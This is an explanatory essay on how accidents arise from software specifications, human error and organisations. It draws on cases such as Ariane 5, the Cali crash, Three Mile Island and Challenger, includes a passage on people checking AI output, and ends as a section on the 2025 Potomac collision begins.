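Ariane 5 had two identical units that measured its position and movement, one in use and one on standby. Their software included a function for aligning the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the function, but its developers kept it, presumably to avoid changing software that worked.

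The function calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The specification required the unit to report a failure and shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed 72 milliseconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

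The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause an error of this kind. They protected only four, to keep the processor's load within a target of 80 per cent of its capacity. They believed that the other three either had physical limits or a large safety margin. This was a reasonable compromise for Ariane 4, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for that trajectory would have exposed the problem. The supplier did not run one, mainly because the specification omitted the trajectory.

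Lions described the two units as "still healthy" when they switched off. The rule that shut them down depended on a second false assumption, that errors came from random hardware faults and not from the program both units shared.

### Does software fail?

Lions and his colleagues wrote that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". Some engineers draw the stronger conclusion that software never fails and can only do something unsafe. Their argument has five steps:

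1. A component fails when it stops doing what its specification requires.
2. Mechanical parts stop because something physical changes, as when a bolt cracks. A program consists of instructions, which do not wear out.
3. Given the same inputs and stored data, a program will do today what it did on the day its author finished it. If it does something dangerous, it would always have done so under those conditions.
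4. The program has therefore not stopped doing anything. Its design was unsafe from the start.
5. In most accidents involving software, the program did what its designers intended, so making it more reliable would not have prevented them.

The second and third steps are correct for a program, though the computer running it can fail. The fifth is a claim about numbers, so it depends on how people count accidents. The blogger acolyer reports in *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* that Leveson reached a similar conclusion about aerospace after studying five losses, including Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander. Five cases are enough to show that the pattern exists, but too few to show how common it is.

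The fourth step relies too heavily on the word "stops". Engineers say that a beam cast from the wrong alloy failed when it breaks, although it never met its specification and so did not stop meeting it. The same is true of a program with a coding error, which has never met its specification for certain inputs. Jackson treats coding errors as a separate source of failures. His example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

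Mars Polar Lander's software also contained an error of this kind. The program was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if the lander received no commands for a set time. After landing, however, it skipped the timer for this switch until a new command arrived. If the main receiver had failed during descent, no command could have arrived, and the program would never have switched to the backup. JPL found nothing unusual in the requirements for this function and classed the problem as a design error in the software. Engineers discovered it only after the loss, when a fault-tree analysis led them to examine the code.

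Software does not wear out, but some dangerous programs fail to meet their specifications. A tester could have found the error in the timer program by comparing it with its requirements. At Warsaw, the same check would not have revealed the problem with wet runways, because the computer followed every specified condition.

Functional-safety standards, which set out how to make electronic safety systems dependable, classify these cases differently. IEC 61508, the general international standard, treats a requirements flaw as one kind of systematic fault, alongside mistakes in design and coding. This grouping makes sense for prevention, because engineers can reduce all these faults only by improving how they specify, design and check the system. But it can obscure the fact that different requirements flaws need different checks. Tracing each system requirement into the software specification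 would have caught the sentence missing from Mars Polar Lander's specification, but not the assumption at Warsaw, which the designers had carried through faithfully.

### Malfunctions and insufficient functions in road vehicles

Car makers divide hazards between two standards. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. For example, it applies when a damaged processor makes an automatic braking system stop the car on an empty road. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could control it. These ratings determine how strict the safety measures must be.

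ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the intended function is insufficient, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The specification may omit a situation, or a sensor or algorithm may perform too poorly in some conditions. For example, an undamaged camera might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, or a program might have been trained on too few such scenes. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and also test for dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified.

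The boundary between the standards depends on what counts as the intended function. Neither standard applies to aircraft or spacecraft, but the earlier cases show how hard the boundary is to draw. The braking logic at Warsaw worked as designed but was insufficient on that runway, so it would fall under ISO 21448. Mars Polar Lander's program departed from a written system requirement, so it would count as a malfunction under ISO 26262. But if the intended function at Warsaw was simply "brake once the aircraft has landed", the braking logic malfunctioned too. A manufacturer therefore has to apply both standards and make sure that the two teams together cover every hazard.

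### Flaw or hindsight?

A requirements flaw has to mean more than the absence of a requirement that would have prevented the accident. Such a requirement can be written after almost any accident, so the category would cover nearly all of them and be useless. It would also include the runway at Warsaw, because a requirement to remove the embankment would probably have made the accident less severe.

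The category of requirements flaws is clearer if it covers only flaws that someone could have identified beforehand from the facts and aims available at the time. Mars Polar Lander easily qualifies, because a written rule already prohibited using early sensor readings and a test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the specialist responsible for the sensors was absent. Ariane 5 also qualifies, because its designers knew the trajectory and had agreed to leave it out of the requirements.

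The Warsaw accident is a less certain example of a requirements flaw. Pilots and designers knew that aircraft sometimes land on one leg and that tyres slide on water, so someone could have questioned the assumption. But the conditions also protected against the reversers opening in flight, and this one accident doesn't show whether looser conditions would have been safer overall. Perhaps the clearest flaw in the specification was that the crew had no way to override it, though a crew could have used an override at the wrong moment.

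Even careful reviewers can judge a design by hindsight. JPL's board wrote that "in hindsight" it would have been better not to read the lander's sensors until it had descended to 40 metres. The designers had started earlier because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions, which was a sensible precaution given what they knew. Their mistake was to store early readings that the system requirements prohibited them from using.

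Engineers can use Jackson and Zave's formula to look for flaws without waiting for an accident. They write down the requirement, the specification and the assumptions, and check whether the requirement follows from the other two. However, they can never be sure that they have listed every relevant fact, and Jackson warns that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Zave's claim that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering is complete is therefore true only of the logic. The formula also cannot show whether the customer asked for the right thing.

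Checking the assumptions behind a specification requires people who know the equipment and the place where it will work. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of published research, makes the same point about checking requirements in general. An auditor can ask to see the assumptions in writing and find out who checked each one. If nobody wrote them down, the auditor can report that as a weakness before anything goes wrong.

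## Operator handling and human error

Specifications contain assumptions about people as well as equipment. A designer may assume that an operator will hear an alarm, understand it and press the right button within a minute. When the operator does something else, investigators usually record "human error", a label that covers several very different kinds of behaviour.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

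James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* explains that, in his scheme, a slip or lapse is a failure to carry out a plan, a mistake is following a faulty plan, and a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule.

A *slip* is a wrong action during a familiar task, such as pressing the button next to the intended one. A *lapse* is a forgotten action, as when a pilot forgets to lower the landing gear.

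A *mistake* is an intended action that the person wrongly believes to be right. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres of fuel, but the overfill protection stops loading at 3,400 litres. The driver remembers checking that the compartment was empty, so he suspects a faulty probe. If he overrides the protection without checking further and the compartment is full, he has made a mistake.

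A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as driving at 64 miles per hour where the limit is 55. The tanker driver's override would also be a violation if he knew of a rule against it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that people often take mistakes for violations when the real problem is a lack of training in the correct procedure.

Mistakes, slips and lapses, and violations need different remedies. According to HSE, training is the key to avoiding mistakes, but it cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to skilled people because they no longer need to concentrate. Better design can make slips less likely or less harmful. To prevent violations, managers first have to find out why people break a rule, since the rule itself may be unworkable.

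### How HFACS codes unsafe acts

Investigators who want to compare hundreds of accidents need fixed categories. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, describe a scheme, known as HFACS, that they first developed from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. It divides errors into three groups:

- *Skill-based errors* include slips and lapses, and also poor technique.
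- *Decision errors* correspond to Reason's mistakes. The person follows the wrong procedure, chooses badly between options, or fails to solve an unfamiliar problem.
- *Perceptual errors* are wrong responses to misleading sensations. At night over dark, featureless ground, for example, pilots feel higher than they are, and some fly into the ground.

HFACS also divides violations into routine ones, which are habits that supervisors tolerate, and exceptional ones, which are neither typical of the person nor condoned. A coder who finds a routine violation must also look for the supervisors who did not enforce the rule.

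Shappell and Wiegmann adapted four levels from Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. From lowest to highest, they are unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In the 2000 version, the preconditions all concerned the operators themselves, such as their fatigue, health and teamwork. Bad equipment design appeared mainly at the top level, as something managers had bought or failed to correct. Someone using that version to classify an accident therefore had no obvious place to record a confusing display. The version in *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* adds the human-computer interface and automation to the preconditions.

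### The crash near Cali

The crew of American Airlines Flight 965, the Boeing 757 whose pilot typed R for the Rozo beacon, made several kinds of error within a few minutes. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, found nothing wrong with the aircraft.

The flight had left Miami late and was descending towards Cali at night. The controller cleared it to the Cali beacon, and the captain programmed the flight management computer to fly there directly. This deleted every waypoint in between from the display, including Tulua, where the approach began. About a minute later the controller offered a straight-in landing on a different runway. The crew accepted, although they now had to descend quickly and study a new chart.

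A pilot typed R, the chart's label for the Rozo beacon. The computer listed 12 beacons, nearest first, but Rozo was not one of them. Colombia had assigned the letter R to two beacons, and because the database could not hold duplicates, its supplier had stored Rozo under its full name. The pilot chose the first beacon on the list, Romeo, 132 miles east-northeast of Cali. The aircraft turned east for about a minute and kept descending.

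When the pilots noticed, they turned back to the right, which took them towards mountains. The ground-proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the end of the cockpit recording. The first officer applied full power and raised the nose, but neither pilot retracted the speed brakes, the wing panels they had extended to descend faster. The plane crashed less than five minutes after the crew had accepted the new runway, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

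The crew's acts fit the two schemes roughly as follows. The detail about the wrong radio frequency comes from the facts set out in *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit's appeal ruling on a claim by a victim's family.

| Act | Reason's type | HFACS category |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the new runway without time to prepare | Mistake | Decision error |
| Entering R for Rozo | Mistake | Decision error |
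| Changing course without the required check by the other pilot | Violation, or lapse if forgotten | Violation or skill-based error |
| Dialling 116.7 for Tulua, whose frequency was 117.7 | Slip | Skill-based error |
| Leaving the speed brakes extended | Lapse | Skill-based error |

The coding of human errors is uncertain where it depends on the operator's intention. A cockpit recorder can show that nobody asked for a check, but not whether the pilot forgot it or decided to skip it.

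### Do operators cause most accidents?

Shappell and Wiegmann cite estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. People often conclude from such figures that operators cause most accidents. They reason that an operator was usually the last person to act and that a different action would have prevented the loss, so the operator's action was the cause.

The last person to act is the easiest for investigators to name, but this does not mean that person caused the accident. Leveson reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and attributed most of the accidents to pilots. It began to take safety in design seriously only when its liquid-fuelled missiles kept exploding and there were no pilots to blame. Reporting is also biased, because organisations generally record operators' actions that made things worse but not those that prevented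 an accident.

The second premise is also often true. At Cali, a different action at any of several points would probably have saved the aircraft. Aeronautica Civil describes a study which found that if the crew had retracted the speed brakes one second after starting to climb, the aircraft could have passed 150 feet above the point where it first hit the trees. But nobody could reasonably expect some of these actions. The crew had seconds to act, few cues that the speed brakes were extended, and an escape procedure that did not mention them.

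Even when both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They establish that the action was a necessary condition of the accident, and an accident has many of those. If the computer had accepted R for Rozo, the aircraft would not have turned towards Romeo. If the brakes had retracted automatically at full power, as they do on some other jets, the aircraft might have cleared the ridge. (Boeing's engineers warned that automatic retraction could make a 757 pitch abruptly, so this was not an obvious omission.)

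Between 1888 and 1894, according to Leveson, 16,000 American railway workers died while coupling wagons. Managers blamed the workers' carelessness and said they could do nothing except tell them to take more care. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, so that workers no longer had to step between moving wagons. By 1896, with installation still unfinished, the death rate had dropped by 35 per cent. Perfect care might have prevented most of the deaths, but the equipment was much easier to change than the workers' attention.

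Aeronautica Civil listed four probable causes of the Cali crash, all failings of the crew. One was that the pilots did not go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing and created too much work. The computer also deleted intermediate points from the screen and named beacons differently from the charts, which the agency classed as contributing factors. Leveson objects that these came before the pilots' errors and helped to produce them, so there was no reason to rank them lower. She is right, but the ranking seems to have had little effect on the agency's advice, since its first two recommendations were to make displays match the charts and to keep the intermediate points on the screen. Boeing had already developed a software change that kept the points on the screen, but nobody had installed it on this aircraft.

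### Hindsight and the written procedure

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Leveson draws on the work of Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, to list its effects. Investigators overestimate how likely the accident looked beforehand, assume that a bad outcome must have followed from bad decisions, and misjudge how prominent a piece of information was at the time.

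At Cali, the captain asked the controller whether he could fly direct to Rozo and then do the Rozo arrival. The request made little sense, because Rozo was almost at the runway. In hindsight it looks like a clear sign that the crew were lost, but the controller had no radar, spoke limited English and was used to crews who knew where the mountains were. Aeronautica Civil concluded that he had not contributed to the accident. The captain kept searching for Tulua on a display that did not show that the aircraft had already passed it. Crews almost never face this situation in normal flying, and persistence usually clears up confusion with a computer.

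Hindsight also leads investigators to exaggerate the importance of broken rules. Leveson reports that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear power plants, because they face time pressure and conditions the procedure writers did not foresee. Their departures from procedure are often sensible and rarely cause trouble. After an accident, however, an investigator who compares what people did with the manual will nearly always find a violation. Following the manual can also be unsafe. At Three Mile Island, one of the operators' major errors was to follow the procedures the utility had given them.

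American Airlines required both pilots to verify a course change before executing it, but the Cali crew did not. To judge how much this explains the accident, an investigator would need to know how often other crews skipped the check and landed safely. If most crews skipped it, the rule had little effect in practice, whereas a rare omission would point more to this crew or to the pressure they had put themselves under.

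Dekker recommends asking why an action made sense to the person at the time. This is usually more useful than listing what the person should have done, but it assumes that the action did make sense, which an investigator ought to establish first.

### What automation does to the operator's job

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator then has to watch a system that nearly always works, although people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens. The operator also gets less practice at the task as the automation becomes more reliable, but must still take over when it fails, often in unusual conditions.

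Automation can also make it harder to know what a system is doing. Aeronautica Civil cites a researcher who often heard even experienced pilots ask, "What's it doing now?" about their flight computer. *Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes a system is in one mode while it is in another, so the system responds in ways the operator doesn't expect. Shappell and Wiegmann describe an airliner that crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972 while its crew were dealing with a burnt-out indicator light. Someone had accidentally disconnected the function that held the aircraft's altitude, and nobody was watching the altitude as it slowly descended.

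An operator may know exactly what mode a system is in and still rely on it too much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out a standard vocabulary in which *misuse* means relying on automation too much and *disuse* means relying on it too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides errors caused by over-reliance into *errors of commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

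The crew at Cali misused the flight computer, partly in ways they had learned. Pilots could navigate mainly by the computer's coloured course line, but the display did not show terrain. Their training treated the computer as something that either worked or failed completely, so when it gave puzzling results, they had reason to think they were operating it wrongly. American had also warned its pilots about this danger in a recent course, taken by over 95 per cent of them, which discussed a Thai Airways crash near Kathmandu where the crew had kept working at the computer while flying towards a mountain. The airline had begun to teach pilots to turn the computer off when it made a situation more confusing. Aeronautica Civil concluded that such warnings were not enough, because a crew that has lost track of its position may not realise it.

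### People checking AI output

Many organisations now ask people to check the output of AI systems, and recent experiments measure how well they do it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who answered questions unaided with people who saw a model's top two suggestions. On 122 items where the model had low confidence, and human judgment was therefore most needed, people adopted its suggestion 77.0 per cent of the time when it was right and 61.0 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the latter increase was not statistically significant.

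People did not do measurably worse with the wrong suggestions than they would have done alone, but they rarely corrected them. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of the questions were too hard for them. Greater suspicion of a machine will not make a supervisor a good check on it if the supervisor cannot do the task.

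The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An employer can reduce the extra work by redesigning the screen.

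Other evidence points towards under-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers coded 9.0 per cent of responses in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other as following wrong advice. In both groups, people discounted correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The test did not cover errors of omission. It also made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods known to reduce over-reliance. This may partly explain why the results differ.

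Rare errors are especially hard to catch. Suppose a system makes one error in 1,000 outputs, and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors but wrongly challenges 2 per cent of the correct outputs. Over 1,000 outputs, the supervisor would make about 20 unnecessary challenges and, on average, 0.8 justified ones. About 25 in every 26 challenges would waste somebody's time, and most people would respond by challenging less. An organisation that tests its supervisors therefore has to measure both how many errors they catch and how much correct output they accept, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends.

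The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), but the Cali crew had probably received a similar warning before their accident.

### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, argues that the people nearest to an automated system often take the blame for events they could barely control. She calls them a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company that supplied it. Her argument applies most clearly to someone who must watch for hours and then intervene within seconds, like the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

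The Cali accident fits this description less well. The pilots had no control over the database, but they could have refused the new runway, stopped descending or switched off the computer. Leveson reports that a jury later assigned 75 per cent of the responsibility to American Airlines, 17 per cent to Jeppesen, which supplied the charts and the database, and 8 per cent to Honeywell, which made the computer. She considers these percentages arbitrary and useless for preventing accidents, although they settled who should pay.

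Some acts deserve blame. DMP, the mining regulator in Western Australia, lists reckless rule-breaking as a type of violation, alongside routine, situational and exceptional violations. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, says that most violations are well-intentioned, but that sabotage is not human error and warrants discipline. Shappell and Wiegmann's examples of exceptional violations include flying under a bridge and prohibited low-level flights through canyons, which redesigning the cockpit would not address.

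Discipline can also change ordinary behaviour. Shappell and Wiegmann point out that motorists drive slightly over the speed limit because the police tolerate it, and that fewer would if they received tickets for it, as they often do on military bases. Discipline works for violations because people choose to commit them, but it does little to prevent slips, which are unintentional.

Training has a better record than the Cali crash alone suggests. Aeronautica Civil attributed the success of the industry's programmes for wind shear and rejected take-offs to practice in simulators, and wanted similar exercises for avoiding terrain. Pilots who have rehearsed an escape with the speed brakes extended will probably remember to retract them more often than pilots who have only read about it.

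One philosophical objection to explaining every error by the design of the system is that it can leave nobody responsible. If time pressure and poor information excuse the pilot, they may also excuse the designer with a deadline and the manager with a budget. An investigator can avoid this by applying the same standard at every level, asking what each person knew, what they could have done, and whether it was their job to do it.

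The Cali litigation depended on what the pilots knew. Under the treaty that governed the claims, families could escape a limit on damages only if the crew had acted recklessly and known that harm would probably result. A lower court had found that any reasonable jury would conclude that both were true. The Eleventh Circuit agreed that the pilots knew they were off course, but held that a jury might find they believed they were still close to the route and safely inside the valley, so it sent the question back for trial. This ruling was narrower than Leveson's account of it, which says that an appeals court rejected the official report's conclusions about the causes.

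### The substitution test and a just culture

Safety managers often use the *substitution test* to decide whether someone deserves blame. They ask whether another person with similar training and experience would have done the same in the same circumstances, given what was known at the time. If so, punishing the individual is pointless, because a replacement would probably repeat the error.

The test gives different results for different acts by the same crew. Most pilots who saw R on the chart would probably have typed R, and Aeronautica Civil called choosing the first beacon on the list a logical assumption. Continuing to descend is harder to excuse. American taught its pilots to stop descending whenever they were unsure of their position, and the first officer had asked where they were more than two minutes before the crash. Still, another crew that believed it was in the valley might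 also have kept descending.

The test has weaknesses. People who know the outcome tend to say that they would have acted differently, so it is better to describe the situation to several colleagues without telling them how it ended. Someone who broke a rule that the whole workforce ignores will also pass the test, but managers still have to explain why they allowed the bad habit.

Reason (2000) describes a *just culture* as one with a shared understanding of where to draw the line between blameless and blameworthy acts, so people may still be punished for blameworthy ones. Reason considers it necessary for a reporting culture, since people are unlikely to report their errors if they expect punishment for an honest slip.

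To check whether an organisation has defined which acts deserve discipline, an auditor can ask managers and operators separately to judge the same few past incidents. If their answers differ widely, the operators probably do not know what they can safely admit, and the organisation's error reports will be incomplete.

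## Interaction and organisation as sources of accidents

Several sociologists and safety researchers think serious accidents come from small problems that combine, or from habits that an organisation develops over years. In their view, it is a mistake to blame an accident on a single part, specification or person.

### Three Mile Island as a normal accident

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) he called it a *normal accident*, meaning one that arises from the nature of the system and is bound to happen at some plant at some time. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* attributed such accidents to a combination of two properties:

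- *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
- *Tight coupling* means that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack or spare time in which to stop it.

A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in familiar ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely disrupts another. Perrow classed nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled.

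At Three Mile Island, a faulty valve in the water-purification equipment probably started the accident. The steam generators lost their normal water supply, and two valves left closed after a test blocked the backup. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened and stuck, letting cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed, but the indicator showed only the signal sent to the valve. Readings from the drain pipe might have revealed the leak, but the valve had already been leaking for weeks, so the operators could not rely on them.

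Emergency pumps began to add water. No instrument measured the water level in the core, and the available readings suggested it was adequate. Meanwhile the level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. The operators feared the tank would fill completely, which can cause serious damage, so they cut the emergency flow by about half, which uncovered the core.

The small leak that made the drain-pipe readings unreliable is a good example of interactive complexity. The coupling was tight because this design's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some other firms' reactors.

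Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, blamed the operators for the accident, and the presidential commission also named the operators' actions as the major cause. Consultants to the nuclear regulator blamed the equipment design, displays, procedures and training. Perrow's own summary, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), was "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

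### The argument that some accidents are inevitable

Perrow's argument has five steps:

1. No design, part or operator is perfect, so small failures will keep happening.
2. A complex system has an almost limitless number of possible combinations of failures. Designers cannot foresee them all, and instructors cannot train people for them.
3. Operators who meet an unforeseen combination explain it as something familiar, and may act on the wrong explanation.
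4. In a tightly coupled system, the damage spreads before they can correct themselves.
5. More warnings and safety devices do not solve the problem, because they add more parts and signals. At Three Mile Island so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off.

The first four steps describe Three Mile Island well. The fifth is not always true, because a change can remove more dangerous combinations than it adds. After the accident, for instance, Babcock & Wilcox made its reactors shut down whenever the turbine stopped, so they depended less on the relief valve.

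An "inevitable" accident may also be unlikely to happen for many years. If each plant has a probability p of a serious accident in a year, the probability of at least one accident in n plant-years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. Perrow expected American plants to accumulate about 400 plant-years in the next five years. The chance of an accident in that time would be about 33 per cent if p were 1 in 1,000, and about 4 per cent if p were 1 in 10,000. An accident is eventually inevitable in both cases, but a government might reasonably accept the lower risk and refuse the higher one.

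At the end of his book, Perrow recommends abandoning some dangerous systems, redesigning others and regulating the rest, as quoted in *normal accidents*, a slide from the internet research group CAIDA.

### High-reliability organisations

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems make contradictory demands on the people who run them. Unexpected interactions require operators on site to use their own judgement, but tight coupling requires central control.

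In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage both. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system, and a utility that ran a nuclear plant, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. On the carriers, orders normally followed rank, but during busy flight operations authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and were encouraged to report mistakes. When a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in, the crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until someone found it. His superiors commended him for reporting the loss.

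These studies are good evidence that an organisation can combine central control with local judgement, but weaker evidence about what prevents accidents, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had bad records. The story of the tool also shows that a carrier can loosen its coupling by sending aircraft elsewhere, which a reactor's operators cannot do with heat while they look for a fault. *High reliability organizations* notes that Leveson addresses the same system features as Perrow but with more confidence.

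### Was Three Mile Island unforeseeable?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that Perrow's concepts are too vague to establish which accidents the theory covers, and that the theory applies to very few accidents. Perrow's 1981 article supports the first objection, since it uses "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing. Without an independent measure of either property, analysts may be tempted to call a system complex because it has had an accident.

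Hopkins argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that ordinary management failures explain even Perrow's main example. Much of the evidence is in Perrow's own article. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the operators cut the emergency water for the same reason as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The plant was running at only about 9 per cent of its capacity, and the operators found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wanted to warn every plant with similar equipment, but their memo stalled in the department that dealt with customers. An engineer at another utility had separately described the same sequence in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. The company sent the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

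Perrow argued in the same 1981 article that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. American utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and the customer department had other urgent work. The new instructions were not clearly right either, since they proved dangerous at another plant a few months later and had to be revised again.

Hopkins's argument is stronger, because the accident was foreseeable. The same valve had stuck at a real plant, its operators had made the same mistake, and engineers had written down what to tell everyone else. Perrow is still right that an organisation with thousands of reports will overlook some important ones, but managers can reduce the number overlooked, for instance by giving someone the time and authority to compare reports.

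### Active errors and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason explained organisational accidents by comparing a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm or a procedure, and its holes are weaknesses. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

Reason distinguished two sources of holes. *Active errors* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects usually appear quickly. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators create, often years earlier, and that do no harm until something else goes wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island made an active error when they cut the emergency water. The misleading valve indicator was a latent condition, and someone could have corrected it beforehand without knowing which error it would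 combine with.

Critics object that drawing the defences as separate slices encourages people to treat the gaps as independent. Suppose three defences each fail on 1 day in 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail together on 1 day in 1,000,000. But suppose half of each defence's failures happen on the 1 day in 100 when staff are badly overloaded. Each defence then has a 50 per cent chance of failing on an overloaded day, so all three fail together on one overloaded day in eight, or about 1 day in 800. This is the organisational equivalent of a common-cause failure. Reason knew that one bad decision by senior managers could weaken several defences at once, so the objection applies mainly to people who use his picture to justify adding another layer.

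### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) offers an explanation, missing from the Swiss cheese model, of why the holes in a system's defences grow. It describes everyday work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the operation is unsafe. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

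People rarely notice how close they are to an accident. In a system with many defences, breaking one rule usually has no visible effect because the other defences hold. Each person can therefore take a small shortcut that seems sensible but is safe only if nobody else takes one.

Rasmussen also devised a diagram, the *AcciMap*, that shows causes at several levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators, the company, its operational managers, the people and events directly involved, and the equipment. The analyst puts each cause at its level and draws lines from causes to effects. In an AcciMap of the Cali crash, the lack of an international standard for navigation databases would be near the top. A line would run from it to the supplier that stored Rozo under a different name from the one on its charts, and another from the supplier to the pilot who typed R. Leveson built on this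 layered view of control to develop STAMP.

An AcciMap makes it harder to end an analysis at the operator's actions, but the causal links drawn in it depend on the analyst's judgement and do not show how much each cause mattered. Drift is also hard to disprove, because almost every organisation is under pressure to save money and an investigator will therefore find that pressure before almost any accident. Drift is a more useful explanation when somebody measures a safety margin over time and can show that it shrank.

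### Accepted deviations before Challenger

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied one such process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and accepted the damage. When they found worse damage after later flights, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

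Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to treat departures from its own original standard as normal. In her account, NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, and formal reviews approved each step. She rejected the common view that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's own managers withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission on the accident later found that only 4 of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had damaged the seals, whereas every colder launch had. Nobody had compared all the flights this way before the decision. Normalisation explains why the damage seemed tolerable, but a better analysis of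 the existing records might have stopped the launch without any change in NASA's culture.

Shuttles often returned with minor defects that the engineers were right to accept, so acceptance alone is not a sign of danger. Accepting a defect mainly because the last flight survived it is more worrying.

### The collision near Washington in 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its official investigation in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, set out the board's analysis for Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

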